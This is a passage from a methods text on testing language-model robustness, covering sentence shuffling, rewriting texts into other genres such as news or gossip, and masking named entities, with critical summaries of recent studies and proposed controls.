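The effect of unfamiliar input is harder to isolate, because few testers can train a new model on shuffled text as O'Connor and Andreas did. An easier substitute is to add a line to the question, for both versions, stating that the sentences may be out of order. If the drop shrinks, the model had probably been treating the order of the sentences as the order of events, which is normally reasonable. If it doesn't shrink, moving a few neutral sentences around shows whether disorder alone causes a drop. The drop that remains after these checks is the best estimate of how much the model relied on the sequence of events.

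All of this assumes that shuffling did not change the correct answer, which only human readers can confirm. One group should answer from the original texts and another from the shuffled ones, because anyone who has read the original will remember the story. If most readers of the order 1, 3, 2, 4 think that Keller signed in the end, a model that agrees with them has made no error. The tester can drop that version or score it against the readers' new answer.

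People also reason differently when the order of the premises changes, even if the order is logically irrelevant. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises prevented some fallacies in most of the models tested, and notes that it often does the same for people. If shuffling lowers human readers' accuracy by 6 points and the model's by 7, it has affected the model only slightly more than the readers.

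## Moving the same content into another genre

A newspaper report, a police statement and a text message can describe the same event. They belong to different *genres*, kinds of text that people recognise by their purpose, audience and conventions. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) uses the word this way for novels, poems and technical manuals, following Lee's *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles* (2001). *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) describes genre conventions as defaults that spare the writer some choices and help the reader understand the text. Readers of a news brief expect to find the main event in the first sentence and expect a reporter to have checked it.

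Genre tends to change together with other properties of a text:

| Property | What it depends on | Example from the Keller text |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | Purpose, audience and conventions | The same events as a personnel memo or a diary entry |
| Topic | What the text is about | A dispute over figures at work |
| Register | The situation in which people use the language | "He asked her to sign" or "He requested her signature" |
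| Dialect | The writer's region or social group | "She would not" or, in Scots, "She widnae" |
| Individual style | One writer's habits | A liking for very short sentences |

Linguists disagree about these distinctions, especially the one between genre and register. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) ties register to the situation and style to the habits of a person or group. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) singles out genre because it stays the same throughout a complete text. Both a sonnet and an academic article can use a formal register, so making the Keller text more formal doesn't by itself change its genre.

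### The Keller text as news and as gossip

As a news brief, the text might read:

> A Halvor Foods employee had cleared her desk by Friday after refusing to sign figures she said were wrong. Maria Keller raised the matter with her manager on Monday, and he asked her to sign anyway.

And as a chat message to a friend:

> you know maria keller at halvor foods? told her boss monday the figures were wrong, he goes just sign them, she said no. desk cleared by friday, yikes

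| | Base text | News brief | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 31 words | 37 words | 28 words |
| Opens with | The complaint | The cleared desk | A question to the reader |
| Point of view | An unnamed narrator | A reporter | Someone who knows the reader |
| The figures | Keller told her manager they were wrong | "she said" they were wrong | Keller told her boss they were wrong |
| Added detail | – | "after refusing" links the two events | "yikes" shows the sender's reaction |
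| What readers expect | Depends on where they find it | Someone checked the facts | Hearsay, perhaps exaggerated |

Neither version contradicts the base text, but both change the evidence on whether Keller lost her job over the figures. "After refusing" in a news lead usually hints at a cause, as does "yikes" in the message. But a careful reader of the brief may also infer that Keller resigned, because a reporter who knew that Halvor had dismissed her would normally mention it. A friend's message gives much weaker grounds for that conclusion.

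A model that changes its answer between these versions may therefore be reading well. *Textual Stylistic Variation* even argues that the content and form of a message "cannot be divorced". If that is right, changing a text's genre always changes something else too, and the tester needs to find out how much.

### Natural and paired genre shift

Instead of rewriting a text, testers can collect texts that people wrote in different genres. In this *natural genre shift*, the genre conventions are genuine and there are no artifacts from rewriting, but the texts also differ in content. A *paired genre shift*, described above, rewrites one text in another genre. This keeps the facts roughly constant, but the new version is an imitation of the genre and includes any errors the rewriter makes.

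Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, used the natural design for AVShift, a German test of whether the same person wrote two texts. They collected forum posts, reviews and stories by the same people from a fan fiction website. Half of the pairs have one author and half have two. The best F1 scores were:

| Texts in the pair | Original lengths | 500 words each, equal training sets |
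|---|---|---|
| Two reviews | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Two stories | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Two forum posts | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A review and a forum post | 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |

The last column comes from a second run that removed two differences between the genres. Story samples averaged 1,358 words and forum samples 173, so Kiefer and colleagues cut long texts and joined short ones by the same author. They also trained on the same number of pairs from each genre. Reviews were still the easiest, and the researchers conclude that genre itself is the main source of difficulty.

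That goes further than the design allows, because length and training size are not the only differences. One author's forum post is about a caterpillar that fell from a bedroom ceiling, their story follows Megatron through dark corridors, and their review advises another writer to use more paragraphs. If a program fails to match these texts, the change in subject or in the person addressed could be the cause as easily as the change in genre.

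A program that always answered "same author" would get an F1 of 0.67 on these balanced pairs, so cross-genre scores of 0.67 or 0.68 in the last column are no evidence that the program recognised any author. The researchers attribute these low scores to the smaller training sets, which is plausible given the score of 0.77 in the full version.

Texts that the same people wrote in different genres can still show that evidence of authorship survives a change of genre. Kiefer and colleagues also used an English collection of news articles and tweets by the same writers. In earlier work on that collection, Llama 3 70B, with prompting alone, scored 0.77 on pairs of articles and 0.79 on pairs of tweets, but only 0.40 on pairs of an article and a tweet. The low score suggests that it classified most same-author mixed pairs as the work of different people. Gemma, another open model, scored about 0.87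 on the mixed pairs after training on the task, so the texts contained enough evidence to link them that the prompted Llama model failed to use.

To find out which features survive, the researchers gave each one a stability score:

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres ÷ variation between authors).

A feature that varies by 0.2 within an author and by 0.8 between authors scores 0.75. A negative score means a change of genre alters the feature more than a change of author. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of more than 4,000 features had a positive score, but between reviews and stories only 48% did. Repeated exclamation marks and certain pairs of small words were among the most stable features. The least stable included text length and many letter sequences that look like fragments of German past-tense verbs, which makes sense if the stories are mostly in the past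 tense.

Other natural designs control more of the differences. *AuthBench* (2026) sorts its texts into length bins. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment with a fully crossed design, in which every genre appears with every topic. The program identified authors with 94% accuracy on a topic missing from its training data and 82% on a missing genre. Because the design is crossed, differences in topic can't explain the effect of genre. But people still wrote each text from scratch, so the design can't show whether a model draws the same conclusion from the same facts.

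### True gossip rewritten as hard news

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) used both a natural and a paired comparison on the same question. Four models read news articles and judged them real or fake. All the articles in the main comparison were true, so every "fake" judgment was a false alarm. The natural comparison used 1,421 entertainment gossip articles and 379 hard-news articles from the same collection. For the paired comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 of the gossip articles in a hard-news style.

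| Model | False alarms, all gossip | False alarms, hard news | The 50 originals | The 50 rewrites | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were clearly more likely to flag gossip. If the style of gossip were the reason, GPT-5.2's false alarms should have fallen by about nine percentage points after the rewrite, but they rose by ten. The rise could be chance, since it reflects seven new errors and two corrections (exact McNemar test, *p* ≈ 0.18). A fall of nine points is unlikely, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to +21 points. Lai would have needed about 135 articles for an 80% chance of detecting a true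 rise of ten points.

The rewrites changed much more than style. Their average length fell by 40%, from 231 words to 139, and they kept only about half of the named entities. Lai checked ten rewrites by hand and found that nine kept the key facts well enough, but with so small a sample the true share could be as low as 56%. An article missing names and details is harder to believe, whatever its style. The hard-news style may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to accept an article, while the missing details made it less likely to. Lai therefore calls the experiment a diagnostic rather than a clean causal test.

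DeepSeek's result is even harder to interpret. When Lai resubmitted the 249 gossip articles that DeepSeek had called fake, using the same prompt and a temperature of zero, the model changed its answer on 94 of them (38%). At that rate, about two of its five false alarms would have disappeared without any rewriting, and the rewrite removed three. DeepSeek also sorted the articles into genres and wrote the rewrites that it then judged, although human coders agreed with 93% of its genre labels in a sample.

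The rewrite also kept the topic the same. A celebrity couple's holiday is still a private matter when it is described in sober prose. Lai read the models' reasons for 85 false alarms, and 35 of them treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Only one person coded the reasons, so the count is rough, but it suggests that part of the natural gap between gossip and hard news comes from the articles' topics.

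### Does point of view belong to genre or to content?

People on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was to blame. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit 2,939 of these posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the quarrel in the first or third person, without the forum's slang. Four models then chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault".

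| Model | Noise floor | Flips, surface edits | Flips, point-of-view edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits stay within the noise floor while point-of-view edits far exceed it. The conclusion about surface edits is doubtful. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, whereas a flip compares one new run with the majority of three. Three runs offer more chances to disagree. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the comparable floor is between a third and two thirds of the reported one, or about 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits probably do have a small effect, at least on GPT-4.1, which exceeds even the reported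 floor.

The large effect is real, but "point of view" may be the wrong name for it. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit mainly removed signs of the forum, for example by changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person edit, so most of the instability appeared without any change of point of view.

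The prompt also changed. For the original posts, it named the forum and offered the forum's labels, such as "Not the Asshole", while for the edited posts a neutral prompt asked about an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault". On unedited posts, just asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, so the new prompt could account for much of the 24.3%. Scoring the original posts with the neutral prompt too would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the edits.

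Whether point of view counts as part of the genre depends on what the tester asks. If the question is what happened, point of view is mostly a matter of presentation. If the question is who was to blame, it also affects the evidence, because a first-person narrator is a witness with something to gain. A sensible reader discounts "She screamed at me for no reason" as one party's claim. In the third person, "She screamed at the main person for no reason" sounds like an established fact, which makes the evidence against her stronger even though the words have hardly changed.

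Third-person edits can also lose facts. In one post, the narrator's ex "gave me his old gaming chair". The edited version changed the ex to a "partner" and left out that the chair had been his. Either detail could matter in a quarrel over who keeps the chair. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in eight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can change how responsible a person seems.

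A genre test should therefore keep the point of view fixed where the new genre allows it, and test a change of point of view separately. A diary entry needs a writer, so the test designer has to choose a point of view. The Keller story would be different evidence in her own diary than in her manager's.

### Emotional stories around fixed facts

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, avoided rewriting the facts at all. They gave eight models short case files with explicit rules and changed only the story that accompanied each file. In one case, a bank requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The models saw the case in three versions:

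- with an emotional account of the applicant's hardship
- with a neutral passage, for example about a botanical garden, within 10% of the same length
- with the credit score raised to 700, which should change the decision

The emotional story had almost no effect. Across nine cases from lending, emergency medicine and university appeals, it changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points relative to the neutral passage (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The decision differed within 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), about equally often in each direction.

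The third version tests whether the models simply ignored everything. They gave the correct new decision 82% of the time overall and 97% to 100% in the lending and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% in two of the university cases. Stable answers mean less in those two cases because the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

In the main experiment, the prompt declared personal stories inadmissible. Chun and Elkins also tested a prompt without those rules that placed the story among the facts. The shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They treat this as negligible, but the interval includes effects that would matter to a lender.

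These results are compatible with the moral-judgment study, because a credit score of 672 settles the case while a quarrel over a gaming chair leaves room for judgment. In that study, verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54% of the time over all edits, and verdicts against the other party only 9%. Chun and Elkins also tried three cases without a clear answer. One of them, about whether a student had made "substantial progress", gave a shift of +8.2 points, but the interval, from −1.5 to +17.9, includes zero, so this is only a hint. The Keller question is closer to the student's case than to the credit score case.

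Their experiment isolates emotional tone, which often changes with genre. It isn't a genre shift, because the case file keeps its form throughout, but its controls are better than those of either rewriting study.

### Controls for a genre rewrite

The first control is a checklist of facts like the one for paraphrases, but it also records who vouches for each statement. Raters mark each statement as kept, changed or missing, and write down anything new. For the Keller news brief, they would mark all the events as kept, "she said" as a change in certainty, and "after refusing" as an addition. In longer articles, counting the names that remain is a quick early check for lost content, though it may miss shortened names and does not detect invented facts.

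Length is easy to control in principle, since the tester can reject any rewrite whose length differs from the original's by more than 10%. But some genres have a natural length, and 231 words is unusually long for a chat message. In such cases, it is better to shorten the base text first and make both versions from the shortened text.

Lai's experiment lacks a comparison with rewriting within the same genre, the control suggested earlier for genre shifts. The rewriter would turn each gossip article into another gossip article of 139 words, with the same facts as the hard-news version. A second comparison is to rewrite the hard-news version back into gossip, as in the double rewriting described earlier. This is especially useful here because facts lost in the rewrite to hard news usually stay lost in the rewrite back to gossip. The raters need to check that the rewriter hasn't invented new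 gossip to fill the gaps.

Invented results show how these versions could change the conclusion:

| Version | Words | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original gossip article | 231 | 22% |
| Shorter gossip article | 139 | 36% |
| Hard-news article | 139 | 32% |
| Hard-news article turned back into gossip | 139 | 35% |

Comparing all four versions suggests that hard-news style lowers false alarms by three or four points and that shortening the articles raised them. A tester who compared only the original with the hard-news version would conclude that the style raises false alarms by ten points. Detecting an effect of three or four points takes many more articles. If 18% of answers flip, a tester needs almost 900 articles for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference.

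None of these versions separates the wording of a genre from what a reader expects of it. A tester can do that by keeping the text the same and changing only its genre label. Lai came close to this by telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. Of the 155 true articles that DeepSeek had classified as fake under the ordinary prompt in the same session, it classified 77 as real under the new one. It still detected about as many fake articles (54%, compared with 51% before). Some of the 77 would probably have changed if the ordinary prompt had been run again. The new prompt also told the model to judge only specific claims, so the expected genre was not the only difference.

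The Keller text allows a cleaner version. The tester introduces the same four sentences either as a newspaper item or as a message from a friend, and runs each version several times. If the answers differ between versions by more than the noise floor, the model is responding to the label, because the story is word for word the same.

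## Masking names and other entities

Like the genre label in the last test, a name can change a model's predictions about the surrounding text. *Entity masking* hides such names. An entity is anything with its own name, such as a person, company, place or product, and many studies also count dates and amounts of money.

Names can affect an answer in two ways. They tell the reader who did what in the text, and they can also cue facts that the model learned in training and that aren't in the text. A drop in score after masking doesn't by itself show which of the two the model has lost.

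### From names to tags

A named-entity recogniser is a program that finds the entities. In the Keller text, it should find "Maria Keller" and "Halvor Foods", as well as "Monday" and "Friday" if the tester also wants to hide dates. Such programs miss some names. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained small models on text with masked names. They checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that their program had found about 87% of the names.

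The tester then links all mentions of the same entity. Suppose the last sentence were "By Friday Ms Keller had cleared her desk" and the program treated "Ms Keller" as a new person. In the masked text, [PERSON-1] would refuse to sign and [PERSON-2] would clear her desk, so a model that answered no would have read it correctly. Cohen and colleagues did not link mentions, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally got different tags. In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) had a language model list the entities before replacing any, which can catch variants such as "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr.

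The same replacements must appear in the question, the answer options and any worked examples in the prompt. If the model answers with a tag, software changes the tag back to the original name before scoring.

The last step is to search for other clues to the hidden name. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, masked company names in news headlines, along with up to 20 products per company, because a mention of the iPhone identifies Apple. Some clues remained. In a headline about a delayed video game, they masked "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the game's title, "Halo Infinite". In another, about merger talks, they masked AMD but left the name of its partner, Xilinx.

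Dates and numbers can also identify a company. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, replaces only the company's name and warns that the exact financial periods, currency and revenue size may still reveal the company. If only some names are hidden, the remaining ones can also help a model identify them. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to supply missing names, and they were right more often when a passage was missing one name than when it was missing all of them.

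### Five kinds of replacement

| Replacement | First sentence of the Keller text | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | On Monday told her manager at that the figures were wrong. | Breaks the grammar |
| Generic tag | On Monday [NAME] told her manager at [NAME] that the figures were wrong. | Gives different entities the same label |
| Numbered placeholder | On Monday [PERSON-1] told her manager at [COMPANY-1] that the figures were wrong. | Looks unlike ordinary prose |
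| Pseudonym | On Monday Sofia Brandt told her manager at Brenmoor Foods that the figures were wrong. | Adds the associations of the new names |
| Another real entity | On Monday Maria Keller told her manager at Enron that the figures were wrong. | Adds facts about the new entity |

The generic tag does little harm here because the Keller text has one named person and one named company. In longer texts, such a tag can make the story impossible to follow. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tried several replacements on MuSR, a reasoning test with long invented stories such as murder mysteries. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with category labels such as "[CITY]" and 0.52 with a marker that showed only that something was missing. The paper gives both 0.70 and 0.73 as its score on the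 original text.

A MuSR text mentions about nine entities, nearly eight times each, so telling them apart matters a lot. Part of the gap may come from scoring, though, because software can't turn "[CITY]" back into a specific city. Deußer and colleagues call their numbered placeholders "pseudonymization", but they did not compare them with invented names.

Testers can substitute another real entity to make the text conflict with the model's memory. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a 2022 version of the Natural Questions dataset in which another name replaces the correct answer in the passage. A model that still gives the original name is answering from memory.

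### A company the model knows

Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A model that has learned this has information from outside the text suggesting that Keller's complaint was justified and unwelcome. It has no such information about Halvor Foods, which is a fictional company.

Replacing either company's name with [COMPANY-1] produces the same text, word for word. Invented results from repeated runs might look like this:

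| Company in the text | "Yes" with the name | "Yes" with [COMPANY-1] | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvor Foods | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Enron | 88% | 67% | 21 points |

The 3-point drop can't come from lost facts about Halvor Foods, but it could come from the odd look of the tag or the loss of the word "Foods". The other 18 points come from the name Enron. A test that uses only invented names can't measure the model's memory, because the model has no knowledge of those names to lose, but it does show how much damage the masking itself does.

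### From a reading test to share prices

Cohen and colleagues trace the method to a reading test that Hermann and colleagues built in 2015 from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The test replaced the names in each article with markers, so that a program had to find the answer in the article instead of relying on prior information about the people involved.

Finance researchers often test trading strategies on old news, but a language model's training data may include information about the later share prices. Glasserman and Lin use the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model might still classify it as bad because its training data included the poor results, an error they call *look-ahead bias*. Or it might classify the headline as good because its training data showed that Google generally did well that year, an error they call *distraction*.

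Glasserman and Lin replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 rate the headlines again. For news from the model's training period, trading on the masked headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Look-ahead bias can only raise returns, so they conclude that distraction lowered returns by a larger amount. For news after the training period, the difference was no longer significant, apart from a borderline result for larger companies.

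However, their definition of distraction covers every difference between the answers to the original and masked headlines except those caused by knowledge of what happened next, so it includes any effect of the strange replacement word. Two other meaningless strings gave similar results, but this shows only that the choice of string mattered little.

### When the model recognises the company anyway

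If masking doesn't change the answers, the model may not have needed the names, or it may have inferred them from the remaining text. Asking the model to name the masked entity tests the second possibility.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with analysts. GPT-4o named the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified a smaller company, the furniture maker Ethan Allen, from a masked excerpt with no names, numbers, places or dates. The excerpt mentioned a retail division, design centers and a large order that had delayed other shipments. GPT-4o also correctly dated the call to the first quarter of 2018.

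The identification rate depends on how thoroughly the tester masks the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on earnings calls. In the first, a standard program replaced the entities with numbered tags, and GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 66.9% of calls. In the second, one language model masked the text and another tried to identify the company and date. If the guess was right, the first model reworded the text, and the cycle repeated up to three times. This cut the rate to 9.0%.

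It also depends on how the tester asks. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, masked news about large American companies, including people, dates and any mention of a price move. They then asked each model to pick the company from four in the same industry. Three commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. If a model recognises a share *r* of the companies and scores 28% on the rest, then

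*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.28 = 0.62, which gives *r* = 0.47.

The same calculation gives 0.64 for the best model, so these models recognised roughly half to two thirds of the masked companies. The open model Laya, at 32%, recognised about 6%.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs, asked models to name the masked company without a list of candidates. The best of ten models had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, not far above chance. This low rate doesn't show that its masking works better than Dehkordi and colleagues', because picking from four options is much easier than naming one company from a whole market.

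A model that can name a company when asked might not use that knowledge to answer another question. In Dehkordi and colleagues' study, the commercial models' ratings of the news matched the overnight change in share price but not the change after the market opened. Laya's ratings showed the same pattern although it recognised hardly any of the companies, so recognition isn't needed to explain the pattern.

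A model's failure to guess a masked name doesn't prove that memory played no part. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model may still draw on what it learned about an industry or the state of the economy. For example, a model trained on text about the 2008 crash might rate a masked article about house prices in 2007 more negatively, even if it can't name any company in it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent success comes from memorised outcomes.

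### Evidence that disappears with the name

Wu and colleagues tested whether masking removes useful information as well as keeping the model from using what it has memorised. GPT-4o mini rated how likely the agency S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within a year, based on 2,488 earnings calls. The calls all took place after October 2023, when the model's training data ends, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

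The unmasked scores still predicted downgrades better. When a company's unmasked score was one standard deviation higher, S&P was 6.1 percentage points more likely to lower its rating. The increase was 4.7 points with numbered tags and 4.9 with the more thorough masking. The researchers also looked at calls from the year before the cutoff, where memory could have helped. The unmasked scores predicted no better there, so the researchers found no sign of look-ahead bias on this task.

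To see which entities mattered, they put back one kind at a time and left the other three masked:

| Entities left visible | Rise in the chance of a downgrade per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All | 6.1 points |
| Numbers and dates only | 5.8 points |
| People and organisations only | 5.8 points |
| Other names, such as products and laws, only | 5.1 points |
| Places only | 4.9 points |
| None | 4.7 points |

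Names are harder to classify than numbers, which are clearly evidence in the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but may be a good one for a profitable technology firm. A model can tell the two apart by name only if it learned something about them in training. A cutoff date rules out memory of the *outcome*, but GPT-4o mini's training data still included a lot about these companies from before October 2023. A forecaster is right to use this information, but a tester who wants to know what a model infers from the text alone has to count it as memory.

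GPT-4o mini could name 67% of the companies after simple masking and 9% after thorough masking, yet its forecasts were about equally poor. This suggests that losing the company's identity was not the main reason the forecasts were poor. The comparison is imperfect because simple masking also hid more of the text, about 19% of the tokens against 12%.

Masking also changed how the model interpreted the remaining text. The researchers asked it to rate ten risk factors and quote a passage in support of each rating. After masking, it rated most of the factors as riskier on average, so masking can push answers in one direction as well as make them less accurate. In some cases the model quoted the same passage before and after masking but gave it a different rating. The researchers estimate that these changes in interpretation account for about 59% of the lost explanatory power, and that lost or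 replaced quotations account for the other 41%.

### Eleven benchmarks

Deußer and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison, giving five models 6,210 items from eleven benchmarks with and without numbered placeholders. Some of the scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answers from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
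| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

RGB and MuSR items both mention entities dozens of times, but only RGB scores collapsed under masking. One likely reason is that the people in MuSR stories are invented, so models have no remembered facts tied to their names. An RGB item also has about 35 different entities, compared with nine in MuSR, which makes the tags harder to tell apart. The experiment can't show how much each difference matters.

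With entities masked, all five models lost between 8% and 11% of their original average score. In points, Qwen2.5 72B lost 6.9 on average and the weakest model, Teuken 7B, lost 2.3. The researchers conclude from the point losses that more capable models depend more on names, but stronger models have more points to lose. More than half of the loss for Qwen and GPT-4o mini came from RGB.

Individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, about when a solar eclipse occurs, masking replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with two numbered location tags. Before masking, GPT-4o mini or another of the tested models chose the correct option, that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun, but it chose a wrong one afterward. The masked question is still answerable because the words "solar eclipse" and "Moon" remain, although Deußer and colleagues use it to show that masking can make the right answer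 impossible to identify. Depending on which tag stands for the Earth, the correct option means that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun or the Sun from the Earth. Both describe a solar eclipse, and no other option is right under either reading. The tags themselves are therefore a likelier cause of the error than missing information.

Masking did make two other questions unanswerable. One asks which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, and the masking hid "Europe". The other gives two exchange rates and asks whether the euro rose or fell, and the masking hid both rates. A wrong answer to either question is not evidence about the model's reasoning.

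Masking can also raise a score by accident. In one medical question, masking removed all but one of the answer options, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right. People should therefore check score gains as carefully as losses.

### Entities that should not affect the answer

A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret when the entity is irrelevant to the task by design. Names, for example, don't affect the solution to an arithmetic problem. When *Fragile Reasoning* replaced the names in 341 such problems, the answer went from right to wrong in 18.2% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 27.3% (Mistral 7B) of pairs. Missing evidence or missing facts about the characters can't explain these errors. The models may have memorised the original wording, because the problems are public, or they may be sensitive to small edits in general. Rewriting the number formats caused more errors, at 39.6% to 63.1%, so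 names were not the models' main weakness. These rates don't count answers that went from wrong to right, so the net loss may be smaller.

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that labels medical articles by the kind of study, such as a randomised trial or a case report. It reads the abstract and details such as the journal and keywords. The label should not depend on which disease or drug was studied. To test this, they replaced every disease, drug, gene, body part and place that software found in the text with another of the same kind. They also randomly deleted, inserted and swapped words.

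The classifier's F1 score fell from 66.8% on the original articles to 57.3% on the altered ones. For a second version, typed tags such as [DISORDER] and [CHEMICAL] replaced the entities in half of the training articles. This version also scored 66.8% on the original articles but fell only to 60.1% on the altered ones. The first classifier had evidently learned to associate certain diseases and drugs with certain kinds of study. When tags replaced the entities in all of the training articles, both scores were lower (66.1% and 59.1%), so some of the masked words had been useful.

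The random edits could delete the word "randomized" itself, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. In a cleaner comparison without those edits, replacing the entities with synonyms hurt the classifier less than replacing them with different entities. The synonyms are in the same places and keep the topic, so they serve as a matched control, and the extra damage from different entities probably comes from the change of topic. Clumsy wording may also contribute, since some of the substitutes were phrases like "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".

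### Masking everything except chosen words

In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) chose which words to keep, whereas the usual procedure is to choose which to hide. They kept function words such as "the" and "because", emotion words, and words associated with styles of thinking, and replaced everything else, including names, numbers and topics, with an underscore. Models then judged whether the writer was high or low on each of five personality traits, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' questionnaire results.

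The largest test used GPT-5.4-mini on 2,468 essays. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| Trait | Full text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.168 | 0.158 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.220 | 0.121 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Agreeableness | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Neuroticism | 0.115 | 0.083 |

All of the correlations are weak, so the model judged personality poorly even from the full text. The masking removed about 30% of the words, and Harbison and Goel report no test with 30% of the words masked at random, so the drop for conscientiousness could come simply from losing that many words. But the model judged all five traits from the same masked essays, so losing words would probably have affected openness and agreeableness too, and their correlations hardly changed. The result therefore suggests that the model judged conscientiousness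 partly by what people wrote about, and agreeableness mostly by the kinds of words that remained.

Evidence from shorter texts is weaker. In 226 introductions that students posted to a course forum, GPT-4o mini's correlation for extraversion fell from 0.226 to 0.062 after masking. With so few posts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. Facebook statuses kept only about ten words each after masking, so a lost correlation there may only reflect how little text remained.

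### Finding the cause of a drop

A tester can separate most of the explanations by masking the same texts in several ways. Invented results for a set of questions about real companies might be:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original names | 84% |
| Pseudonyms | 77% |
| Numbered placeholders | 74% |
| One generic tag for every entity | 66% |
| Original names, with as many other words masked at random | 80% |

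Pseudonyms keep the text natural and the entities distinct, so the 7-point drop from real names to pseudonyms comes mostly from losing what the real names conveyed. The further 3-point drop with numbered tags suggests that the model handles tags worse than names, although a pseudonym may also hint at a person's gender or nationality. The last 8 points, between numbered and generic tags, are lost because generic tags make it unclear which entity is meant. Deußer and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini the text was anonymised made no difference, so explaining the masking in the prompt doesn't replace testing with pseudonyms.

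Masking random words measures how much damage gaps do regardless of which words they hide. Here it lowers the score by 4 points, while masking the names with numbered placeholders lowers it by 10, so the names matter more than an average word. The tester should use the same style of tag for both and average over several random choices, because one choice might hide "refused" and another only "anyway". Cohen and colleagues used a similar control in training. Models trained on text with random gaps did only slightly better than ordinary models at answering from a supplied passage, while models trained on text with masked names improved more.

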